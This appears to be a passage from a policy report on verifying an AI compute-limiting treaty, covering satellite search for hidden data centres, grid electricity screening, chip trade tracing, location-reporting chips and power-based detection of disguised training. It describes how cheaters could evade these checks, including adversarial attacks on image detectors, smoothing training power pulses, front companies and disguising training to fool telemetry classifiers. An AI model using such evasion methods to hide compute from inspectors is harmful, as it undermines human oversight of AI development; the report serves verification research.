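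Some large data centres lack the usual signs even though nobody is trying to hide the buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI leaves that design out of its cooling model and expects such buildings to become less practical as newer chips draw more power in the same space.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a state actively hides its sites, outsiders cannot rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. This is a judgement, since there seems to be no public trial in which one team hid a data centre and another searched for it, and it is unknown how often inspectors would catch a disguised site.

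Using several kinds of sensor makes disguise harder. Radar works at night and through cloud, and thermal cameras pick up heat that a painted roof or a net would not hide. The Cipher Brief's *The future of intelligence* gives the example of ships, where radar finds a metal hull in a storm, an optical satellite then identifies the vessel, and anyone hiding has to defeat both at once. A ship at sea has few others around it, but a data centre in a converted factory can look like a factory to every sensor, because none of them reveals what is under the roof.

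Repeat satellite passes help most during construction. A large data centre typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and a disguise has to work at every stage, including the months when the foundations are exposed. More passes also give more chances of a cloud-free picture. They add much less once the site is finished, because its outside hardly changes, and a cheater who converts an old building skips the most revealing stages.

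### Fooling the software

Automated search gives cheaters another target, because they may be able to fool the software even where a human analyst would plainly see the building. One classification divides the possible attacks into four types. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the examples that a model learns from. A detector trained on a map that anyone can edit, as the solar and wind detector was, would be exposed to this. In model evasion, small changes to a picture, or a pattern on the object itself, cause a trained model to misclassify the object. Data inference recovers the training examples, which could reveal the sites inspectors already know about. Model extraction uses repeated queries to build a copy of the detector, which a cheater could use to practise avoiding detection.

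Some of the research that He cites tested physical patterns against detectors that work on aerial images. Such patterns are harder to use against satellites, because they have to be large enough to register in pixels 30 to 50 centimetres wide and keep working in different weather, light and viewing angles. He says that the security implications for satellite images still need thorough investigation. Changing the image file avoids these difficulties, but the attacker first has to break into the computers of the inspectors or their supplier.

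He suggests that such patterns could in theory also create decoys, harmless objects that overwhelm the system with false alarms. For data centres, decoys seem a lesser danger than evasion. A pattern that fools only the software wastes a few minutes of inspectors' time, because a person who looks at the picture will dismiss it. A decoy good enough to fool the person too would need something like real cooling equipment and a real substation, which are expensive.

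Human review works much less well against evasion, because a picture that the software passes as harmless never reaches a person. Inspectors would have to review some unflagged pictures too. If they checked a random 1% of these each month, they would have only a 21% chance of seeing a given hidden site within two years, and they might still overlook it. A second detector, built differently and trained on different examples, could scan every picture and would catch most disguises that fool only the first. However, the adaptive attacks on language models described earlier suggest that this may not help much if the cheater can test disguises against both detectors.

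He's own proposals are broader: strict control over access to data and models, more robust models, better monitoring of the systems, shared knowledge about threats, and plans for handling successful attacks. These are sensible, but He doesn't measure how much any of them would reduce the success rate of an attack.

### Faked pictures

Image generators have made it easy to fake a convincing satellite picture, but there appears to be no public case of one deceiving an arms inspectorate. The main obstacle is getting the fake to inspectors, who receive the pictures they order from the satellite operator. A forger would have to corrupt the operator's systems or alter the files in transit. Pictures from the inspected state, an anonymous source or social media are much easier to fake, and inspectors should treat them as tips.

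Provenance checks address the first route. An operator can digitally sign each image when it comes down from the satellite, so the buyer can confirm that nobody has altered the file since. The signature is only as trustworthy as the operator, and a government might pressure a company in its own country, so inspectors would want pictures of the same place from operators in different countries. A forger would then have to make a fake agree with several companies' images, the free Sentinel-2 series, and any radar and thermal images, from before and after the date on the picture.

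Fakes may do more damage by casting doubt on genuine evidence. A government caught cheating could dismiss the picture as AI-generated, and a rival could circulate a fake to frame a compliant state. Disputes over data centres are relatively easy to settle. A missile test is over in minutes, but a building stays where it is, so doubters can order a new picture from an operator they trust. Delay is the greater risk, because the cheater may finish a training run or move the chips before the dispute is settled.

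## Electricity data: finding undeclared computing sites on the grid

A site too small to stand out in a satellite picture still needs electricity, and a utility usually meters how much it uses. Parshall works out how far these measurements could narrow a search of the United States for hidden sites, starting with the largest site that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unregistered, one with 16 H100 chips.

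Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts. Real jobs draw about 80% of that, so 16 chips take about 16 kilowatts, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling. The total is the 26 kilowatts mentioned earlier, and it hardly changes between day and night. A house using 20 times the usual amount would stand out, and would probably need a second air conditioner running through the winter. Parshall therefore focuses on the country's roughly 21 million commercial and industrial meters. About 85% of the commercial ones are smart meters, which can record consumption every 15 minutes or every hour.

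### Sites with their own meter

The simplest test uses each customer's average load and load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A business that closes at night typically has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains a model around the clock comes close to 1. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, so average load alone leaves far too many candidates. But among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share holds for the roughly 490,000 American buildings with loads that large, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check.

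That estimate is rough because the measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, with almost no industrial sites. None fall between 25 and 50 kilowatts, the range where a 16-chip site on its own meter would be.

*How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic, arguing that a steady load of 100 kilowatts, about 100 H100s, would go unnoticed among the millions of American businesses with refrigeration, telecoms equipment or night shifts. Parshall's figures make that hard to accept for a site with its own meter, because fewer than a million commercial buildings average even 25 kilowatts and most of those use much less at night.

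A cheater might avoid the meter by tapping the power line before it. Utilities look for such taps by energy balancing. Electricity leaves a local substation on lines called feeders, of which the United States has about 200,000. The customers' meter readings, plus a few per cent lost as heat in the wires, should add up to the reading at the head of the feeder. If 5,000 kilowatts enter a feeder, its customers' meters record 4,800 and the wires should lose 150, then an unmetered load is drawing the other 50.

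Parshall tested the idea with data from the Caltech campus. At a substation meter carrying about one megawatt, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, enough to hide a 26-kilowatt site switching on. Subtracting the readings of downstream meters reduced the typical fluctuation to about 4 or 5 kilowatts, but the largest jump on an ordinary day was still 19 to 24 kilowatts, which the site would only just exceed. Caltech's meters also report every second, whereas a utility would have 15-minute or hourly readings from perhaps a thousand customers per feeder.

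Energy balancing cannot find a site that pays its bills, because the site's consumption is counted in both the electricity supplied and the electricity billed. The load-factor test can find such a site but misses any site that bypasses its meter, so inspectors need both tests.

Faster measurements could reveal more, because chips in a training run work in step and their power use rises and falls in a regular pulse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for this pulse at a declared facility's own meter. Parshall looked for it further up the grid by adding recorded training jobs to real grid recordings. The detector found the pulse in nearly every hour or hardly at all, depending mainly on how the site was wired. A cheater could also smooth the pulse, which would use an estimated 4% to 10% more electricity, but nobody has measured how well that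 works at a real installation.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Parshall set the detector to allow about one false alarm a day on each line, which would come to six million a month over 200,000 feeders. The pulse and energy-balance tests use recordings from only two campuses and appear in appendices that Parshall describes as mass-produced by Claude, so their results are best treated as preliminary.

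### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A cheater can avoid both tests by having a larger business host the chips. The utility then sees a factory or hotel using somewhat more electricity. Instead of trying to detect these sites directly, Parshall calculates how many possible hosts inspectors would have to visit at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The study assumes that a host would attract attention if its average load were less than five times that of the hidden site, so it counts only the American sites large enough to escape notice. It then applies the formula for many sites given earlier.

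| Chips per site | Possible hosts | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 235,000 | 13 sites, 24,100 visits a year | 131 sites, 2,650 visits | 1,313 sites, 270 visits |
| 128 | 21,000 | 2 sites, 8,200 visits | 18 sites, 1,630 visits | 174 sites, 180 visits |
| 2,048 | 700 | 1 site, 330 visits | 1 site, 330 visits | 12 sites, 80 visits |

Larger sites are easier to find because few businesses use enough electricity to hide them. A single site for the 10^27 run would need about 20,000 chips and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial plants in the country are big enough to hide that load. Satellites could also easily detect a site of that size.

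Inspectors who do not know the size of the hidden sites have to cover every size, which takes about 40,000 visits a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 800 for 10^27. An agency the size of the US workplace-safety inspectorate, which makes about 30,000 visits a year, could make enough visits for the two larger runs but not quite enough for the smallest.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets an even lower limit, 10^24 FLOP. On Parshall's assumptions, two 16-chip sites could finish a run of that size in two years, and inspectors would need about 91,000 visits a year to have the same chance of finding one of them. Random visits are a realistic way to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but not the treaty's limit.

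The two-year window assumes that the treaty has slowed progress in chips and algorithms. Parshall calculates that at today's pace, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a later run on better technology would overtake it. But finishing sooner doesn't help a cheater who uses many small sites. A run that takes a fifth of the time needs about five times as many sites, so each random visit is five times as likely to find one, and inspectors need about the same number of visits per year.

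Other assumptions favour the inspectors more. The table assumes that utilities would notice every hidden site that makes up more than a fifth of its host's load. Parshall tried a very simple screen that flags customers whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of the sites it was meant to catch. A miss rate that high roughly doubles the number of random visits. If inspectors also overlook the chips in half of the buildings that contain them, the number doubles again. The total would then be about 10,600 visits a year for the 131-site run, which is still manageable, and about 96,000 for the 13-site run.

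The table also leaves out visits to customers the screen flags by mistake. When no hidden sites had been added, the screen flagged 17 of 804 meters. Nearly a million American accounts are in the size range the screen has to cover, so the same rate would produce about 20,000 false flags a year. Inspectors could clear many of these by asking for an explanation, such as a new production line, but the follow-up could easily take more work than the random visits.

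### What utilities have found

Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size, mainly because theft costs them money. In British Columbia, the lamps at a typical cannabis farm that stole its power drew an estimated 20 to 32 kilowatts. In *Letter from Greg Reimer* (2016), Reimer, an executive at the provincial utility BC Hydro, wrote that theft rose sharply after a law let local governments obtain lists of homes with high electricity use. The utility estimated that theft grew from 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 to 850 a few years later. Screening the bills apparently led growers to bypass their meters.

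BC Hydro then installed smart meters, analysed their data, sent out more field inspectors and began balancing its feeders. BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program* reports that this cut theft by more than 80%. These are the utility's own figures, and an opposition politician accused it of inflating the original estimate to justify the meters, which Reimer denied. Energy balancing probably accounts for only a small part of the cut. Parshall notes that theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro started adding grid devices to its theft detection only in October 2014. It eventually had 9,116 measuring points, about six per feeder, most of them on equipment it already owned. The same density across the United States would take about 1.2 million measuring points.

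By early 2016, BC Hydro expected electricity theft to fall to 175 gigawatt-hours a year or less. That could still run about 770 sites with 16 chips each. But treaty inspectors have an easier task than a utility, because finding one site can expose a whole programme. If a search had only a one-in-five chance of finding each site, it would almost certainly find at least one of 131, unless they all shared a disguise that worked.

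For about a decade, Sacramento's utility searched the records of its 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing, without any suspicion of electricity theft, and gave police more than 33,000 tips. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group representing the plaintiffs, reports that a court ended the programme for violating a state law on the privacy of electricity data. The threshold for suspicion had fallen from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month to 2,800, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would use. By EFF's account, the utility's analysts admitted that air conditioning or a large house could explain such use, and one analyst had used 3,500 kilowatt-hours in the previous month. Sheriff's deputies wrongly accused one plaintiff, who uses more electricity than average because of a spinal injury.

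A search for AI chips could use a much higher threshold and leave out homes, which would avoid most of those mistakes. Parshall adds that American law protects businesses from searches less than it protects households. Even so, the case shows that inspectors cannot assume they will have access to the data, and a treaty would probably need domestic legislation to secure that access.

Malaysia offers a closer parallel, because many of its electricity thieves run computers to mine cryptocurrency. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) reports 5,133 cases between 2021 and 2025. Malay Mail (2026), reporting the same parliamentary session, describes them only as cases "involving smart meter users" and puts the losses at RM41 million, or about RM8,000 each. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) puts the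 national utility's losses to crypto mining at over a hundred times that total. So smart meters seem to have caught many small thefts but few of the large ones. The utility also checks for tampering and has tested meters at the transformers that supply groups of customers, and inspectors use drones and handheld thermal devices. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) gives the results of the raids, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them without knowing how many machines went undetected.

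China's experience suggests that many mining sites escaped detection. In 2021 its government banned cryptocurrency mining and ordered a search for abnormal electricity use. Parshall cites Cambridge University data showing that China's share of Bitcoin mining was almost nothing that August and 22.3% in September. The Cambridge researchers took this as a sign of substantial underground mining.

Nearly all of these cases involved people who stole electricity or ran a business at household rates, which gave the utility a reason to look. A treaty cheater can pay the commercial rate. The nearest precedent is Chelan County in Washington State, where most of the unauthorised miners were paying customers. The utility's methods included watching for sustained spikes in use. By March 2018 it had identified 28 operations and shut down 19.

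### What machine learning adds

A fixed threshold applies the same limit to a cold store and an office. A trained model can compare each customer with similar businesses, allow for the weather and combine many weak signs. This matters because adding a rule to a simple screen can make it miss more hidden sites. When Parshall also required the load factor to rise along with consumption, false flags fell from 17 to 4, but the screen lost 46% to 69% of the hidden sites it had originally caught. Parshall expects the real improvement to come from combining different kinds of measurement.

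Results from utilities are encouraging but hard to interpret. The Spanish company Endesa announced in 2021 that AI had doubled the success rate of its fraud inspections to 50%. But in 2024, about 17% of its 428,000 inspections found fraud, compared with 20% of those prompted by tips from the public. The 2024 total may include many routine checks that AI did not select. In Russia, the telecoms company MTS says its statistical model has found several hundred illegal mining farms since the start of 2024. In the Irkutsk region alone, the electricity retailer suspected more than 8,000.

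If a model ruled out nine-tenths of the possible hosts without excluding any hidden sites, inspectors would need only a tenth of the random visits. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, the number would fall from 91,000 a year to about 9,100, which is within the capacity of a large agency. Nobody has shown that a model can do this.

Developers would at least have plenty of data to train a detection model. Electrical loads are additive, so developers can create realistic examples by adding the recorded power use of a training job to a real customer's history, as Parshall did. A cheater with the same data and a copy of the model could use this method to practice evading detection, but the chips would still use the energy. The host would have to explain the extra consumption or cut its own use to offset it. AI could help inspectors check the explanation against other records, for example by flagging a factory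 that uses 15% more electricity than last year but has not hired anyone or shipped more goods.

### Generators, and governments that control the meters

Parshall sets aside sites that generate their own power. *How to Catch a GPU* treats self-generation as the main weakness of power monitoring and a fairly easy way to conceal a site of any size. It also warns that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make private power plants look normal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. A state with a naval reactor programme might therefore be able to power a very large site without using the public grid.

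Generating power on site leaves other traces. Gas turbines need a pipeline and give off hot exhaust, and observers counted the ones at xAI's Memphis site from the air. An industrial plant that diverts power from its own power station to hidden chips has to burn more fuel, sell less electricity or make less of its product. In the United States, Parshall notes, such a plant reports its generation monthly and the grid operator meters what it exports. Small generators are harder to spot, but a diesel one supplying 26 kilowatts would burn very roughly 200 litres a day. A cheater with 131 sites would need regular fuel deliveries to all of them, and more people would know about the project. On-site generation defeats the electricity data completely, but it makes a widely scattered programme much harder to run.

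A government that is cheating poses a more serious problem, because it controls the meters that Parshall's domestic search relies on. It could order its utility to alter a few customers' records. If it left the feeder readings alone, the missing energy would show up as a gap in the balance, but the gap might be too small to notice. British estimates of annual losses on local networks are uncertain by about 0.15% to 0.3% of the electricity distributed. On a system the size of BC Hydro's, that would be 9 to 18 megawatts, while all 131 sites in Parshall's example together draw only 3.4 megawatts.

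Undeclared computing sites may be easier to hide on other countries' grids than on America's. A country with more heavy industry has more large customers that run day and night, whose demand could mask a site's. In Brazil, 6.7% of the electricity entering the distribution network in 2023 went unbilled because of theft, faulty metering and similar causes, so a few more missing megawatts would be hard to notice. China's State Grid already compares the electricity supplied through each local transformer with the amount customers' meters record, which could help Beijing find private cheaters. But State Grid has treated monthly losses of up to 7% as acceptable. By Parshall's arithmetic, where normal losses are 3%, a 16-chip site stealing its power would push losses above 7% only if the area's average load were less than about 650 kilowatts.

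Foreign inspectors would need measurements that the host government could not alter. Installing their own meters on every feeder would be extremely expensive, and the readings would reveal activity at factories and military bases. They could instead place sealed meters on a random sample of feeders for a few weeks at a time and compare the results with the utility's records. A government with advance warning could switch off its hidden chips while the meters were there, but it would lose computing time, and the sudden drop in load might reveal the site.

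## Trade, company and financial records: tracing chips

Someone has to make, sell, ship and pay for a chip before it can be used, and most of those steps leave records held by other people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread training across many buildings, while the chip supply chain is narrow. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. Inspectors at those factories could count new chips before any buyer could hide them.

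### From factory to rack

| Step | Record | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Output counts, serial numbers | Chip maker and its suppliers |
| Sale | Orders, invoices, statements of who will use the chips | Chip designer, server maker, buyer |
| Transport | Waybills, insurance | Shipping companies, insurers |
| Border crossing | Product code, value, weight, origin and destination | Customs offices on both sides |
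| Payment | Transfers, loans | Banks |
| Installation | Leases, power contracts, warranty claims | Landlord, utility, server maker |

Inspectors can buy customs records from many countries through commercial databases, so these records are easier to obtain than most of the other kinds. Their product codes are broad enough that an AI server can share one with an ordinary server, but price and weight help tell them apart. A server with eight H100s costs at least $250,000 and weighs about 130 kilograms, so it costs far more per kilogram than most computers.

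Software that joins these records must first work out which ones refer to the same company. A firm may appear under a Chinese name in one register and two English spellings in another, so the program also compares addresses, directors and registration numbers. It then builds a network that links companies through shipments, payments and shared directors. Language models can help by reading scanned invoices and company filings in many languages. The program then scores how unusual each company or shipment looks. A young firm that suddenly orders thousands of servers would score highly, as would a buyer whose premises have too little electricity to run what it bought.

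Unusual trade often has both an innocent and a suspicious explanation. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the chips on to other countries, and both were plausible. The United States had already asked Malaysia to monitor every Nvidia shipment it received, Malaysia's trade minister said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025).

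There seem to be no published tests of such scoring on AI chips. The closest measured result comes from ordinary customs fraud. In *DATE* (2020), Kim and colleagues trained a model on five years of import records to rank shipments by how likely they were to be fraudulent. About 2.2% of the test shipments were fraudulent. Among the 1% that the model ranked highest, 93% were fraudulent, or about 41% of all the fraud in the test. The result is strong, but agencies hunting for smuggled chips have far fewer proven cases to learn from, and smugglers adapt.

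### Chips with an owner, and chips without

Public information already provides part of a register of chip owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* breaks down the world's AI chips by company and type of customer. In the version that *How to Catch a GPU* uses, 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips had a named owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to owners in China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

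Many of the 4.5 million chips in that gap belong to ordinary firms too small for anyone to list separately, so the gap is not a count of hidden chips. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that anywhere from hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

The figure of 15.7 million is also less certain than it looks, because it doesn't come from tracking individual chips. Epoch AI starts from estimates of total sales and divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, assigning ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria". An error of 1% would be 157,000 chips, about 600 times the 260 needed for the illegal run worked out earlier. Ownership data also don't show who uses the chips, because most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. A smuggled chip could easily be counted in the 15.7 million under the company that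 first bought it.

### How much smuggling gets through

Chip smuggling into China is the best available test of tracing, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's computing capacity and would be enough for 2,500 clusters of 260 chips.

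Public allegations, most of them not yet tested in court, account for almost 300,000 of these. The rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the diverted chips, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the allegations were true, a detection rate of 80% would imply 375,000 smuggled chips, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million.

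Epoch's second method starts from the sellers. Trading these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch's two methods gave similar medians, 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because the methods share some cases. Treaty inspectors could not rely on the second method, because a government hiding a violation would not let dealers advertise.

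### What exposed the known cases

Trade data alone have exposed some shipments. AEOW/INPACT (2025) used export records to identify six consignments of Nvidia chips, worth $642,060 in all, on their way to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but doesn't prove smuggling, because customs offices can also classify the same goods differently or disagree about where they came from.

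The suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, came from comparing import records with a physical count. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none are. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used trade data and six months of government records to describe a web of owners who may have ties to China. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors alleged that three men had diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers, among others (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

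Those charges extend a case from March against people connected with the American server maker Supermicro. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. When Supermicro's auditors came that August, the defendants allegedly showed them a warehouse of non-working replicas. Surveillance cameras later filmed the defendants preparing some of the same replicas for a US government inspection.

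Prosecutors have said more about this evidence, and about encrypted messages between the defendants, than about what first raised suspicion. According to the indictment, the buyer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Comparing its orders with its leases and power contracts should have shown the mismatch.

Allen's *Written Testimony* to Congress cites journalists who interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. The journalists also learned that smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other machines before an inspection. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes how private messages exposed methods of supplying China and Russia.

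Two very large cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Yet one Chinese dealer said that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and a single order of that size would supply the illegal run.

Exposure also tends to come late. The charges in the Supermicro case came about ten months after the spring shipments, which is long enough for three such runs. The US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the charges, though. Late discovery still has some value, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal the earlier deliveries and where they went.

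### Front companies and rented chips

Smugglers mostly rely on familiar methods, such as front companies, unmarked boxes and false statements about the final user. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of the men charged in December allegedly used companies he owned to hide who was placing the orders. These methods add too little cost to stop a government. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would raise the cost of 260 H100s from about $8 million to at most $16 million.

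A company that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company that carried its training data on hard drives to a data centre in Malaysia and trained a model on rented servers there. The company had signed an earlier rental agreement through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, but when Singapore tightened its controls, the data centre's operator asked it to register in Malaysia. No chips moved, so every shipping record could be accurate. Inspectors would have to trace the rental contract, the payments and the subsidiary's ownership instead.

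In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to restrict such rentals. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 50% utilisation, that many could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, so the rule would not enforce a limit as low as the draft treaty's. Faisal also relays a report that Nvidia now asks neoclouds, newer companies that buy AI chips to rent out, for customer lists before it allocates any chips.

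Such controls also burden honest buyers. Under the new rules, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller said that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements.

### Chips that report their location

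Paper records show where a chip was supposed to go. Inspectors could check where it is by having it answer signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, the chip signs its replies with a secret key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

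On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. The tool estimates location from data sent by the servers and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date. It also cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not from the Malaysian towns across the strait.

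The tool covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million. A smuggler would not run it. But if every chip had to report, inspectors would notice when one stopped, and they would know which chip it was and who last had it. They would still have to allow for chips that were broken, in storage or at secure sites with no outside connection. If 1% of the world's chips failed to report for such reasons, inspectors would have about 200,000 to explain.

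Industry may resist going further. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Reporting a location is milder, since it doesn't disable anything. But a treaty would need a tool that China also trusted and that worked on other makers' chips. Nvidia has published Fleet Intelligence as open source, which should make it easier for other governments to check what it collects.

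### Making a false story agree

Invoices were easy to forge before AI, and the Supermicro indictment describes false papers good enough to support $2.5 billion of orders. Better forgeries would therefore help smugglers little. Making a false story agree with records that other people keep is harder. Suppose a diverted shipment leaves traces with five parties the cheater doesn't control, such as the chip maker, a customs office, a shipping company, a bank and a landlord. If each set of records has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a contradiction, the chance that at least one does is 67%. Using AI to make the cheater's own documents perfectly consistent with one another would not change that figure, but bribing two of the five parties would cut it to 49%.

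AI could still help the cheater by predicting what the outsiders' records will contain and fitting the cover story to them. It could also run dozens of small front companies, each with its own correspondence and a plausible reason for every order. If that halved the chance of a contradiction in each set of records, the overall risk of a contradiction would fall to 41%. But more companies would mean more bank accounts, directors and deliveries that have to look right.

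All of these figures depend on somebody comparing the records. Anyone could have found the $3.2 billion difference between the Chinese and Malaysian statistics, and the customs offices did not need to share secrets to notice it. AI helps inspectors most by comparing records constantly and at low cost, and for large shipments through independent countries, this probably outweighs its help to forgers.

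The advantage is much smaller against a government that controls several of the records. The Malaysian gap appeared only because Chinese customs recorded the servers as they arrived. Beijing could have hidden the servers by leaving them out of its records, and the two countries' figures would have roughly agreed. A government that makes its own chips also controls the first record in the trail. Inspectors would then need their own extremely accurate counts at the factory and in the data centre. A shortfall of 50,000 chips at one company is hard to miss, but a shortfall of 260, about one in 78,000 of the world's stock, could be mistaken for breakages and clerical errors.

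## Disguised workloads: telling training from permitted work

Even with an accurate count of chips, inspectors can't tell whether the ones declared for inference are secretly training a forbidden model. Few laboratories would let a rival's inspectors read their code or their customers' messages, so researchers have looked for evidence in the power that chips draw. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that this would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Four studies from 2026 have since tested the use of power data against operators who try to hide their training.

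### What training looks like from outside

To answer a request (inference), a chip runs text through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change, and an optimiser update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

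Inspectors cannot rely on that ratio alone, because a power reading does not show how much text the chip has processed. A busy chip can draw as much power answering requests as it does training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports tests of 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them, the balance between calculation and memory traffic fell within the range typical of training.

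Timing is more distinctive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update is the most recognisable part of training. During the update, the chip mainly moves data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly drops. The pulse in the whole data centre's power draw, mentioned earlier, comes from chips pausing together about once a second to exchange results. Customers' requests arrive irregularly, so they normally produce no steady pulse.

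### Learning to recognise training

Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine of these once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the text or the model. Their 1,404 runs covered nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and 421 of the runs were disguised training. Their detector was a random forest, a program that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, detecting 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips all doing permitted work would have about 3,100 of them wrongly flagged at any moment.

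Gargiulo and Kulp measured a side channel, a physical by-product of computing that outsiders can pick up. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, using 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and another 680 of disguised training. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when the work was undisguised and the language models were new to it. Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 samples a second, so a slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

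### Disguises that the detector has not met

Those headline figures cover only undisguised work and disguises the detector had already been trained on. To test it on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari ran a five-round contest. In each round they invented disguises, tried them on the existing detector and then retrained it. The retrained detector caught every disguise it had been trained on. They also ran held-out tests, in which they left one kind of disguise out of the training data and checked whether the detector still caught it.

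| Round | New disguises | Caught by the existing detector | Caught after retraining, with that disguise held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, imitating other software | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one chip or several | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| 5 | Designed with full knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

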